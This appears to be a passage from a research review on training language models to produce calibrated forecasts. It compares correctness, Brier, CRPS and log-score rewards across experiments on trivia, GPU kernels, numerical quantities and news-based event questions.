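Correctness training lowered the calibration error on familiar questions and raised it on unfamiliar ones. After training, the model put almost all its confidences between 90% and 100%. A model that always reports 100% has a calibration error equal to its error rate, which would be 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the unfamiliar questions, and the table shows these same calibration errors. Calibration improved where accuracy rose closer to the model's fixed, very high confidence, and got slightly worse where accuracy stayed the same.

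The confidences also went from barely distinguishing right answers from wrong ones to not distinguishing them at all. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On HotpotQA, it fell from 0.54 to 0.50, which is no better than chance, while RLCR raised it to 0.69.

The small changes from the untrained model need some caution, because Damani and colleagues collected the confidences differently. The untrained model usually stated its confidence in its response, but the correctness-trained copy completed a sentence about its confidence that they appended afterwards. The gap between the two rewards is much larger and doesn't come from the prompt. The correctness-trained copy's error on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34 when they told it to analyse its uncertainty first, and the RLCR copy's error was still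 just 0.09 when they told it to skip that analysis.

With other starting models, correctness training left calibration on unfamiliar questions roughly unchanged. Calibration error stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and went from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. RLCR lowered it to 0.20 and 0.17, respectively. On HotpotQA, correctness training cut OLMo-2's error from 0.79 to 0.38 as its accuracy rose from 16.4% to 61.7%, while Qwen3's error went from 0.34 to 0.36. Results from all three models therefore support adding a Brier term, but the evidence that correctness training alone does harm comes mainly from one of them.

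All these figures concern only the model's confidence in its chosen answer. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Since only one answer could be right, the total should not exceed 100%. On HotpotQA, the RLCR totals clustered around 100%, but on unfamiliar questions both trained copies exceeded 100%, and the copy trained on correctness did so by more. Training with a Brier reward on one answer at a time had not produced a consistent distribution over the alternatives.

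### Several answers with probabilities

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write three different answers in one response. Their correctness reward counts how many of the three are right. A second version also asks for a confidence $q_i$ in each answer and subtracts the average Brier score:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{3} c_i - \frac13\sum_{i=1}^{3}(q_i - c_i)^2.$$

If only one answer can be right, a separate format reward keeps the three confidences from adding up to more than 100%. The confidences then form a distribution over the answers the model gave, with any remaining probability left for other answers.

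Their medical task resembles forecasting in that the model sees a few symptoms and several diagnoses remain plausible. A model trained to give a single diagnosis produced about four distinct diagnoses on average across thirty samples. The model trained to give sets produced about eight across ten responses of three diagnoses each, and it also found more of the correct ones.

However, the single-answer model could still produce alternatives when Puri and colleagues asked it to list three diagnoses in one response. Almost all were distinct, and the list's coverage score for correct diagnoses was 0.67, compared with 0.62 for three separate samples from the same model, 0.31 for the untrained model's list and 0.79 for the set-trained model's. The comparison with the untrained model somewhat overstates the benefit of training, since an answer had to match the reference wording exactly and training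 teaches that wording. The result still fits the theory's distinction between the two kinds of distribution, because correctness training narrowed what the model sampled but had much less effect on what it could write on request.

The written probabilities depended more on the reward. For single-answer models, the calibration error for the top diagnosis was 0.34 after correctness training and 0.02 with a Brier term. For set-trained models, it was 0.16 after correctness training and 0.01 with a Brier term. The set-trained models were less accurate here, with the top diagnosis right 42–43% of the time, compared with 50–55% for the single-answer models.

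On HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, the Brier term worked less well for sets of answers than for single answers. The top answer in a set had a calibration error of 0.31, against 0.13 for a model trained on single answers with a Brier term. Puri and colleagues found that the model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although fewer than 30% of its sets contained the right answer. The reward penalised this, but training did not remove it. An event forecaster that did the same would leave no probability for outcomes it hadn't listed.

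### Probabilities over eight ordered outcomes

The closest test of the question for stated distributions comes from computer engineering. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, and engineers often try thousands of versions to find a fast one. In *GPU Forecasters*, Khan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models predict from the code alone how much faster or slower a kernel would run than a reference version. The model writes a probability for each of eight ranges of speed-up, ordered like the measles options, from much slower to more than four times as fast.

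They trained copies of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with three rewards. One was 1 if the range with the highest stated probability was right and 0 otherwise. The others added to this either

$$1 - \tfrac12\sum_{b=1}^{8}(p_b - y_b)^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1 - \tfrac17\sum_{k=1}^{7}(F_k - Y_k)^2.$$

Here $p_b$ is the probability of range $b$, $F_k$ is the total probability of the first $k$ ranges, and $y_b$ and $Y_k$ are the values these would have if the model were certain of the true range. The left-hand term uses the Brier score, which treats every wrong range alike. The other term uses the CRPS, which penalises probability more the further it lies from the true range.

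Training ran for 20 rounds, with eight attempts at each comparison. The test set had 480 kernels, spread about evenly over the eight ranges. The table shows three measures. The share of speed-up recovered is found by ranking the kernels by the mean of each stated distribution, timing only the top few, and comparing the fastest of those with the fastest overall. Calibration error is measured on the probability given to the most likely range. Forecast error is the distance between that range and the measured speed-up, in multiples of the reference speed.

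| Reward | Speed-up recovered | Calibration error | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 82.9% | 0.441 | 0.643 |
| Correctness | 81.6% | 0.410 | 0.761 |
| Correctness + CRPS | 81.8% | 0.416 | 0.743 |
| Correctness + Brier | 84.9% | 0.335 | 0.773 |

Correctness training slightly improved calibration by the usual measure, but it made confidence a worse guide to the size of the errors. Khan and colleagues grouped the forecasts by confidence and calculated a mismatch score, which is 0 if the average error always falls as confidence rises and 1 if it always rises. The untrained model scored 0.22. Correctness training raised this to 0.52, because the model became confident about some kernels that it misjudged by a wide margin. With the Brier term, the score was 0.05.

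A user deciding which forecasts to trust would therefore have been worse off after correctness training, even though calibration error improved. This fits the theory, since the reward depends only on the highest probability, and the other seven can change without affecting it.

The differences in recovered speed-up are harder to interpret because they are all smaller than the standard deviation of the untrained model's figure across three repeats, which was 3.85 percentage points. The repeats also drew new forecasts from the same model without repeating the training, so they don't show how much a second training run would have differed.

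Khan and colleagues were surprised that the CRPS did no better than the Brier score, since the CRPS accounts for the order of the ranges. One possible reason is that the CRPS term is small. Suppose the model thinks two neighbouring ranges are equally likely. Reporting 50% for each, instead of 100% for one, raises the expected reward by 0.25 under the Brier version but by only 0.036 under the CRPS version, which divides the score by seven. Both versions add 1 for naming the right range. The CRPS term may therefore have been too weak to change much in a short training run, and the resulting model resembles the one trained on correctness alone. Giving the CRPS term more weight, or removing the correctness term, would be a fairer test.

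A more basic limitation is that none of the three measures scores the whole distribution, so a model could improve on all of them while its probabilities for the extreme ranges got worse. The experiment also tested the models only on new kernels for the six programming tasks they were trained on.

### Numerical answers

Park and colleagues ran the closest test for sampled distributions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict a single number from text, such as the running time of a kernel or the solubility of a molecule. One arm used the point-error reward, another used the CRPS of a group of twelve samples, and a third used ordinary supervised training on the right answers.

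The CRPS scores a group of samples, but the training algorithm needs a reward for each one. Park and colleagues therefore reward each sample by how much worse the group's score would be without it. In the earlier example, with samples of 3, 4 and 8 and an outcome of 5, the CRPS was 0.89. Removing the 8 would worsen it to 1.25, so the 8 gets a reward of 0.36. The 4 gets the same reward, but the 3 gets only 0.11 because the 4 already covers that side of the outcome. Under squared error, the 8 would have had by far the worst reward.

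The table gives the CRPS on the test set, scaled within each row, with the standard deviation of the samples in brackets.

| Quantity | Supervised | Point-error reward | CRPS reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel running time (ms) | 0.307 (0.014) | 0.411 (0.001) | 0.339 (0.005) |
| Program memory (bytes) | 0.071 (2,070) | 0.072 (0.002) | 0.070 (303) |
| Solubility | 0.307 (0.171) | 0.296 (0.157) | 0.279 (0.255) |
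| Hydration energy | 0.460 (0.317) | 0.478 (0.179) | 0.420 (0.311) |
| Lipophilicity | 0.505 (0.219) | 0.561 (0.056) | 0.498 (0.128) |

The point-error reward gave the narrowest samples on all five quantities. The most extreme case was memory use, where the model's predictions missed by about 29,800 bytes on average but its samples for a given program differed by a tiny fraction of a byte. A user who took that spread as the model's uncertainty would conclude that the model was certain.

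Park and colleagues also checked how many outcomes fell inside the models' 90% ranges, after rescaling the spread of every model's samples to fit the errors as well as possible. The share still missed 90% by an average of 42 percentage points for the point-error reward, 15 for supervised training and 3 for the CRPS reward. If the ranges were always too narrow, 42 points would mean that they contained about 48% of outcomes. Rescaling did not fix the ranges for the point-error reward, which suggests that the samples had lost information about which predictions were uncertain, as well as being too narrow overall.

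The CRPS reward produced better distributions without reducing accuracy. The average of 32 samples had a smaller point error under the CRPS reward than under the point-error reward on all five quantities. For hydration energy, the root-mean-square error was 2.36 compared with 2.56. This is partly because errors on opposite sides of the true value cancel. In the running-time task, the samples fell on both sides of the true value for 53.6% of kernels under the CRPS reward and 37.7% under the point-error reward. Rewarding variety directly worked less well. A bonus for variance improved the point error on lipophilicity but not the ranking of running times, and a bonus for randomness in word choice improved neither.

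Supervised training had the best CRPS on running time, an exception to the general result. Park and colleagues trace this to a few difficult kernels, and the CRPS reward does slightly better if they drop the worst 2%. That may be reassuring for most purposes, but a planner worried about an extreme outbreak cares most about cases like the ones they dropped. The CRPS-trained model was still overconfident on the dropped kernels.

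They ran a separate test of unfamiliar inputs with a smaller model and artificial data. The outcomes in this test were truly random, drawn from two overlapping bell curves whose positions depended on an input $x$. They trained on values of $x$ from −6 to 6 and also tested beyond that range. The CRPS-trained model followed the pattern better outside the training range than the other language models did. Their scores for this task measure only point error and ranking, although they knew the true distribution and could have compared the samples with it directly.

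### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

In these experiments, rewarding honest uncertainty usually did little harm to accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that training for accuracy inherently conflicts with training for calibration. Suppose a model's average confidence exceeds its probability of being right, and it tends to be more confident when it is right. Training that makes right answers more likely will then also raise its average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it. They prove that the two training directions partly oppose each other.

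The proof, as they set it out, treats $r$ as fixed when it works out how to improve calibration. But accuracy training raises $r$, which narrows the gap from the other side. If calibration is measured by $(q-r)^2$ and we count both effects, their measure of agreement between the two directions becomes

$$2(q-r)\,r(1-r)(1-d),$$

where $d$ is the average confidence in right answers minus the average confidence in wrong ones. Since $d$ can't exceed 1, this is never negative for an overconfident model. So the conflict doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. Damani and colleagues' results on familiar questions are an example of accuracy training that reduced the calibration error of an overconfident model.

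Ma and colleagues' experiments give some evidence of a conflict between accuracy and calibration. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with either a correctness reward or RLCR. On the AIME 2024 competition, RLCR gave a lower calibration error than the correctness reward (0.224 against 0.515) but also lower accuracy (32.8% against 40.0%). However, that competition has only 30 problems. Across five mathematics tests, RLCR was more accurate on three and less accurate on two, and it averaged 56.5%, against 57.4% for the correctness reward. It was less accurate on all three programming tests, by 1 to 5 percentage points.

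Their remedy, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward to the words that state the confidence. That reward is $-|q - t|$, where $q$ is the stated confidence and the target $t$ combines the attempt's own outcome with the share of right answers in its group of eight. DCPO reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128. Applying both rewards to the whole response gave 57.3% and 0.258, so separating them seems to help.

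In the same tests, whether correctness training seems to help depends on the measure. The calibration error of stated confidences fell from 0.435 to 0.372 because accuracy improved. But AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so the confidences became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities the model assigned to its own words show the same pattern. Ma and colleagues also report that a measure of overconfidence alone rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By its formula, this measure should never exceed the ordinary calibration error, which was 0.248, so that figure is hard to interpret.

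### From mathematics and kernels to world events

The narrowing of sampled answers should carry over to world events, and it may well be worse there. In mathematics, a model can learn to solve almost every problem of a given type, so that confidence near 100% becomes accurate. But if the most likely outcome of an event has a 60% chance, a model that is always certain can't get its calibration error below 0.40, however long it trains. The improvement in calibration that came with rising accuracy in mathematics and trivia would therefore stop much sooner for world events.

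Measurements of kernels and molecules are nearly fixed while events are uncertain, but this difference matters less than it appears, because the model can't run the kernel and so still faces real uncertainty. In both cases, training also supplies one outcome per question. The variety of the questions differs more. A model trained on thousands of kernels for six tasks can learn how widely speed-ups usually vary, whereas an event forecaster may see only one or two questions about each quantity and must judge its spread from much less data. The test kernels were also chosen to be spread evenly over the eight ranges, but a surge in measles cases is rare, and a forecaster must learn how rare.

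Some of the remedies won't work for forecasting without changes. DCPO's target relies on the share of right answers among eight attempts, which in mathematics estimates how likely the model is to be right. In forecasting, all eight attempts at a question share one outcome. If they all name an option with a 60% chance, the group's share is either 100% or 0%. The reward $-|q-t|$ then averages −0.48 for an honest confidence of 60% and −0.40 for a confidence of 100%, so it would train the model to be overconfident. Keeping the separation but using a Brier score for the confidence would avoid this.

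The training algorithm can also cause overconfidence. Standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that with random outcomes, this pushes a model towards extreme predictions even under a proper score. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model makes two attempts, forecasting 80% and 90%. Under the Brier score, the 90% forecast does better than the 80% forecast by 0.03 if the event happens and worse by 0.17 if it doesn't, so the 80% forecast is better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the two differences the same size, so the 90% forecast, which does better four times out of five, earns the higher average reward. Leaving out the division, as Damani and colleagues did, removes most of the bias. *AlphaBet* (2026), which also leaves it out when training event forecasters, shows that with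 several options the division can also flatten a distribution or shift probability between options.

Evidence from forecasts of real events is more limited but points the same way. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) examined Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which its developers had trained on news questions with a method based on checking answers. The model was overconfident at every sampling temperature they tried, although probes of its hidden states gave better-calibrated confidences. We can't tell from a single trained model how much of the overconfidence the reward caused.

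Results on events are better when the reward includes a proper score. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on questions written from daily news, with names or short phrases as answers. Training improved accuracy and calibration on events from May to August 2025, and the gain in calibration extended to ordinary benchmarks. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that training with each of the proper scores tested gave lower Brier scores and calibration errors than the untrained model had. Xu and colleagues say that training on news questions with accuracy and Brier rewards has not yet been tested in expert tournaments or with real money, and warn that rewarding a single outcome can teach a model to rationalise whatever happened.

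## Experiments that train on yes/no questions with proper scores

Most published work on training event forecasters uses yes/no questions, because markets and news stories supply thousands of them and each has a clear outcome. In theory, training with a proper score on these questions neither damages nor protects the rest of a model's distribution. Such training has improved yes/no forecasts fairly reliably, provided that developers leave out one common step of the training algorithm, but almost nobody has checked how it affects the quantiles.

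### From news story to reward

*Future-as-Label* describes the usual procedure. Developers take a collection of dated news articles, choose a cutoff date, and have a language model write yes/no questions about events that should be settled after that date. One question in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* is whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The forecasting model reads the question and summaries of ten articles published before 3 December 2025, reasons about them, and then gives a probability.

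A second model, the resolver, reads later articles and records whether the event happened. *Future-as-Label* used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the resolver and discarded questions it couldn't settle confidently. The resolver never sees the forecast, so the forecaster can't learn to influence its answers. The resolver's mistakes could still bias the forecaster if they all went in one direction. For example, a resolver that recorded "no" whenever it found no report of an event would train the forecaster to give probabilities that are too low.

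The developers do all this after the events, so they don't have to wait for outcomes. The method works only if the model's original training data ended before the events and the prompt contains no later information. Leaks are common. Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions their pipeline selected contained the answer, and a model trained on uncleaned questions became worse at forecasting. Turtel and colleagues describe a subtler leak. A market on whether something will happen by a distant date usually settles early only if the event happens, so a collection of settled questions can contain too many yes outcomes. Their test set includes only questions originally due to close by the time they collected the data.

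During training, the model answers each question several times (four in *Future-as-Label* and eight in most of the other studies), and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If the outcome is surprising, all the answers get low rewards, and the comparison removes this shared effect.

Single outcomes are still a noisy guide to probabilities. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of 80% beats a forecast of 60% by 0.12 on the Brier score when the event happens and loses by 0.28 when it doesn't. The 60% forecast is therefore better by only 0.04 on average. That advantage reaches two standard errors after about 100 such questions, while separating 60% from 65% to the same standard takes about 1,500.

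In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) tested how much this noise matters by training a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One copy learned from the answers themselves. For another, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with 100 or 0 at random, to imitate yes/no outcomes. The second copy ended up closer to the first in one run, and closer to a copy rewarded only for the format of its answers in another.

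Levy then used Polymarket prices as targets instead of outcomes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained this way on questions from the 512 busiest markets, matched market prices better than Anthropic's much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Training on prices removes most of the noise that comes from using outcomes, but the test measured agreement with the market, which could be wrong. The method also doesn't help with whole distributions unless people trade on many thresholds of the same quantity.

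### Why dividing by the standard deviation distorts a proper score

The step to leave out is GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can cause overconfidence. *AlphaBet* works out the effect for any number of outcomes. If $q_k$ is the true chance of outcome $k$ given the evidence, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the attempts' rewards when $k$ happens, then in large groups training pushes the model towards

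$$\tilde q_k \propto \frac{q_k}{\sigma_k}$$

instead of $q_k$. (A small constant added to $\sigma_k$ for numerical stability makes little difference here.) The two are equal only if the rewards vary by the same amount whichever outcome happens.

On a yes/no question they usually don't. Suppose the attempts vary slightly around a forecast $c$ of 80%. Under the Brier score, their rewards vary four times as much if the answer is no as if it is yes. With $q$ as the true chance of yes, the target becomes

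$$\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q} = \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

If the true chance is also 80%, the target odds are 4 to 1 multiplied by 4 to 1, or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Once the model reaches 94%, the target moves to 64 to 1, or 98%. The log score gives the same formula. An honest forecaster would therefore drift towards certainty on every question whose true chance isn't 50%.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* found this pattern in an artificial task with twenty categories of event. With the division, forecasts went to 99%, the highest value allowed, when the true chance was above 50%, and to 1% when it was below. It also tested a real language model, Qwen3-4B, using laboratory experiments on genes. Calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it, but the share of forecasts on the right side of 50% was nearly the same, at 67% and 68%. *AlphaBet* ran a similar comparison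 on event questions, some with more than two options. The division made both the Brier score and the log score worse, whichever was used as the reward, but it hardly changed how often the top option was right, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would not have shown the damage.

Turtel and colleagues saw the same drift when training on news and markets. With the division, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Many of the forecasts made with the division were exactly 0 or 1. For example, when asked whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least twenty times in a press conference, the model wrote that the chance was "extremely low, almost zero" and answered 0.000. Some extreme forecasts are justified, so these shares alone don't measure calibration, but an event that can happen should not get a probability of zero.

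Turtel and colleagues report the drift as a problem of scaling up to about 100,000 questions, but long training alone doesn't seem to cause it. A version trained on the larger set without the division finished better calibrated than it started. However, leaving out the division led to some answers that mixed Chinese with English or broke down into gibberish, so they added penalties for such text and for missing explanations. With these penalties, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme after training on the larger set.

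### Accuracy and calibration on new yes/no questions

Turtel and colleagues started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They tested it on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had been settled. In the test, they scored an answer with no readable probability as a forecast of 50%, which is more lenient than the penalty in training. *Future-as-Label* trained Qwen3-32B with a log-score reward on 5,120 questions, then tested it on 500 more from the same pipeline and on 293 human-written questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site.

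| Test questions | Reward | Brier score before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Brier | 0.215, 0.192 | 0.089, 0.054 |
| Metaculus | Log | 0.247, 0.179 | 0.218, 0.104 |
| Generated from news | Log | 0.243, 0.198 | 0.173, 0.060 |

The Polymarket row shows the version trained without the division. Turtel and colleagues got a similar result, 0.190, by averaging seven answers from a model trained with ReMax, a related method that subtracts a learned baseline. OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, scored 0.202, and the market price scored 0.151. In *Future-as-Label*, the trained model also beat Qwen3-235B, a model about seven times as large. Taking the median of seven answers from the untrained model gave Brier scores of 0.239 and 0.248 on the two test sets, so repeated sampling could not replace training.

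Researchers at Lightning Rod Labs, a company with its own software for generating such questions, worked on both studies and on the five-score comparison below. Afifi and colleagues independently found a similar gain in calibration. Training on 2,113 questions reduced their model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128 and raised the share of questions it answered from 79% to nearly 100%. But its Brier score after training was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% to every question. The test was hard because the market had not settled the questions and the models couldn't see its price. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, scored 0.256. Still, the result shows that a model's calibration error can fall by almost a third while its forecasts score no better than a constant 50%.

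### Five proper scores compared

All strictly proper scores have the same optimum, but they differ in how much they penalise each error. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* tests whether this matters. For a true chance $p$ and a higher report $r$, the expected cost of the error is

$$\int_p^r (t-p)\,w(t)\,dt,$$

where the weight $w(t)$ depends on the score. The Brier score gives every probability equal weight. The log score gives most weight to probabilities near 0 and 1, and the spherical score gives somewhat more to the middle. The other two scores take their weights from beta distributions. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, with a peak at 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%.

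The researchers trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, each with a different score. All five runs used the same 7,076 questions, 200 training steps and eight attempts per question, and none divided by the standard deviation. Each model then answered each of the 965 test questions five times. AUROC measures how well the probabilities separate events that happened from those that didn't.

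| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | AUROC | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
| Log | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |

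Of the test questions, 28.5% ended in yes, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would score 0.204. The untrained model was 0.018 better than that and the best trained models were 0.039 better, so the gain from training is larger than it first appears.

Beta(8,8) gained least, probably because so many of these events were unlikely. Its weight at a probability of 10% is less than a thousandth of its weight at 50%, so forecasts of 10% and 1% score almost the same. This makes it a poor choice for a developer who cares about rare outcomes, even though it is strictly proper.

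The researchers also used a statistical model of how forecasts relate to outcomes to split each gain into parts due to changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that correlates with outcomes, and noise is the part that doesn't. The figures below are percentages of the untrained model's Brier score, as estimated by the statistical model.

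| Reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Under every reward, more than half of the gain came from reducing bias. The untrained model gave too many high probabilities, and the trained models moved many of their forecasts down. A user could make some of that correction without training by adjusting the probabilities afterwards. The log-trained and Brier-trained models scored nearly the same, but the Brier-trained model distinguished likely from unlikely events better, and the log-trained model was less noisy. Noise matters less to someone who can average several answers. Taking the median of five answers from the untrained model lowered its Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, a third of the improvement that training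 achieved.

The comparison between rewards is weaker than the comparison with no training. It covers one starting model and one set of questions, with one training run for most rewards and the same settings for all five. The amount of computation also differed between rewards, despite equal numbers of training steps, because some rewards led to much longer answers.

The researchers repeated the training runs for the log and Brier rewards with three random seeds each. The average Brier scores were 0.165 and 0.166, respectively, and the Brier reward's lead in AUROC disappeared. The log reward kept a lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, although its worst run had a higher error than the Brier reward's best run. The differences in information and noise also persisted. The safest conclusion is that most proper scores help on yes/no questions, and choosing between log and Brier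 matters much less than using one of them.

### Adding a reward for accuracy

A yes/no question gives the model its two possible answers. The roughly 52,000 news questions that Chandak and colleagues generated require it to think of an answer itself, such as the name of the next prime minister of Ukraine, and to state a confidence $q$ in it. The researchers compared a reward for correctness alone, the reward of Damani and colleagues described earlier, and a version of it with a second correctness term:

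$$R = 2c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Rewarding correctness alone led to confidences so poor that the model would have scored better by always reporting zero. With the reward of Damani and colleagues, the model learned to answer "Unknown", with almost no confidence, to about 40% of questions. If the model honestly reports a probability $p$ of being right, its answer earns $p^2$ on average, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns only 0.0025 more than "Unknown". Adding a second correctness term to the reward raises the value of that guess to 0.0525, and with it "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. Accuracy improved, and calibration didn't get worse.

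The accuracy reward damaged confidences when used alone but helped when combined with a Brier term, which penalizes inaccurate confidences. However, the reward covers only the chosen answer. Chandak and colleagues treat the probability of every other answer as zero, which they acknowledge isn't strictly correct, and they leave scoring several answers to future work. They also removed all questions with numerical answers, so the model never had to forecast a quantity.

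### Transfer to options and quantiles

A model trained to predict the probability of an event may not predict the distribution of a quantity well, or vice versa, although Xu and colleagues treat the two as outputs of the same forecasting problem.

No published experiment appears to have trained a model only on yes/no questions and then compared its quantiles, or its probabilities over a full set of options, before and after training. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) noted that training work had concentrated on yes/no outcomes, and suggested comparing that approach with direct training on several options or continuous quantities. *Future-as-Label* says its method extends naturally to such outcomes but tests only yes/no forecasts, and Afifi and colleagues leave questions with several options to later work.

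In the closest test, Chandak and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-8B on different kinds of questions, then tested them on 207 short-answer questions. They used their adapted Brier score, on which higher is better and a model that reports no confidence in any answer scores zero.

| Training questions | Score on short-answer questions |
|---|---|
| None | −0.009 |
| 20,000 yes/no | 0.004 |
| 10,000 yes/no and 10,000 short-answer | 0.065 |
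| 20,000 short-answer | 0.086 |

Training on yes/no questions barely changed the score on short-answer questions. Chandak and colleagues call the effect a minimal gain in one place and harmful in another. Training only on short-answer questions also did not improve forecasts on yes/no questions from Metaculus. Training on a mix of the two worked best overall.

This suggests that forecasting skill depends partly on the form of the question. But the two training sets also differed in other ways. The short-answer questions came from *Forbes* articles, while the yes/no questions came from Manifold, a prediction site, and went back five years. The model may already have known many of the older outcomes, so it could have earned rewards by remembering instead of forecasting. A single answer with a confidence also conveys much less information than a full distribution.

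*AlphaBet* applied the method of Chandak and colleagues to another open model, GLM-4.5-Air. The method trains on mostly short-answer questions and some yes/no ones, so this test does not isolate the effect of yes/no training. On the Forecast-Dojo benchmark, where the model must give a probability for every option, the Brier score summed over options worsened from 0.731 to 0.765. Spreading the probability evenly would score 0.771. Accuracy rose slightly, from 41.6% to 42.8%.

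That is the pattern we would expect if training on one answer at a time harmed the rest of the distribution, but it is weak evidence. The confidence intervals overlap, and on a second benchmark, FutureX, the Brier score improved from 0.612 to 0.583. The trained model also made fewer searches and read fewer articles than the original (8.3 tool calls per forecast, down from 12.4), so it may have done worse because it had less information.

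When the researchers trained the same model directly on distributions over options, using the Brier score, it did much better, scoring 0.626 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.528 on FutureX. Given identical articles, the trained model still scored about 0.06 better than the model before training, so it had learned to report better probabilities as well as to find better evidence. Its training set mixed yes/no questions with questions that had more options, so we can't tell from this experiment what the yes/no questions contributed.

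The closest attempt for numerical distributions is by Mantic, a forecasting company that trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* explains that the model describes several scenarios, each with a weight and a curve for when the event might happen, instead of writing the probability directly. A program combines these scenarios into one distribution over time, reads off the probability that the event happens before the deadline, and applies the Brier score to that probability.

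The model therefore writes a full distribution, but the reward depends on only one point of it. The probabilities for different dates in one answer can't contradict each other, and because deadlines vary across questions, training may still have taught the model sensible distributions over time. Mantic could test this by scoring the distributions against the dates when events happened. The post reports only yes/no results, a rise from 38.6 to 45.8 on a log score scaled so that 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones 100. It also says Mantic has begun training on numerical and multiple-choice questions.

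Without a direct test, the split into bias and information gives some idea of what might carry over to distributions. Better use of evidence should help a model place the centre of a distribution. The reduction in bias is less promising, because some of it may come from learning that the events in these questions usually don't happen. A model that learned to cut its probability of yes by a quarter would say 19% instead of 25% when asked whether there will be 2,400 or more new measles cases, and 56% instead of 75% when asked whether there will be fewer. The two answers add up to 75% instead of 100%, and neither shows how far apart the model's quantiles should be.

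Chandak and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of inconsistency. Their training reduced violations of the rules of probability by 15% on average across ten checks, but it increased violations of the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100% by 46%. Their model learned mostly from short-answer questions, so yes/no training may not be the cause.

A direct experiment would be fairly simple. Developers could train one copy of a model on yes/no questions about a few thousand quantities with known outcomes, and train another to state quantiles for the same quantities under the CRPS. They could then ask both copies and the untrained model for quantiles of new quantities, and compare the CRPS and the coverage of the 90% ranges. If the yes/no copy had a better CRPS than the untrained model, its training would have carried over to whole distributions. If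 its probabilities on yes/no questions improved while its quantiles stayed the same or got worse, a good Brier score would be poor evidence about the distributions that users need.

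## Tests in which stronger models gave worse distributions

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether training on point accuracy degrades distributions, but researchers have compared already trained models on both kinds of forecast. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, published in May 2026, Merrill and colleagues found questions on which more capable models gave better yes/no probabilities but worse distributions. The worse distributions are an example of inverse scaling, in which more capable models do worse on a task.

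### A benchmark built on a game

Their main test uses FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game modelled on the *Civilization* series. Several computer-controlled civilizations build cities, raise money, research technologies and fight wars. The researchers stop each game at turn 60 and write a report of about 350 lines on its state and history, including each civilization's treasury every five turns. A language model reads the report and forecasts later turns. Because the games are new, a model can't have seen the outcomes in training.

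*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses matched numerical and yes/no questions about games. In one game, a civilization called the Komi had 19 cities at turn 60. Models forecast how many it will have at turn 240 and, in the matching question, whether it will have more than 25. For numerical questions, they give five quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The set has 2,310 numerical and 4,655 yes/no questions from eleven games, at seven horizons between turn 90 and turn 270. The models could read the game reports well, since all nine that Lee and colleagues examined closely had Brier scores below 0.032 on questions about turn 60 itself.

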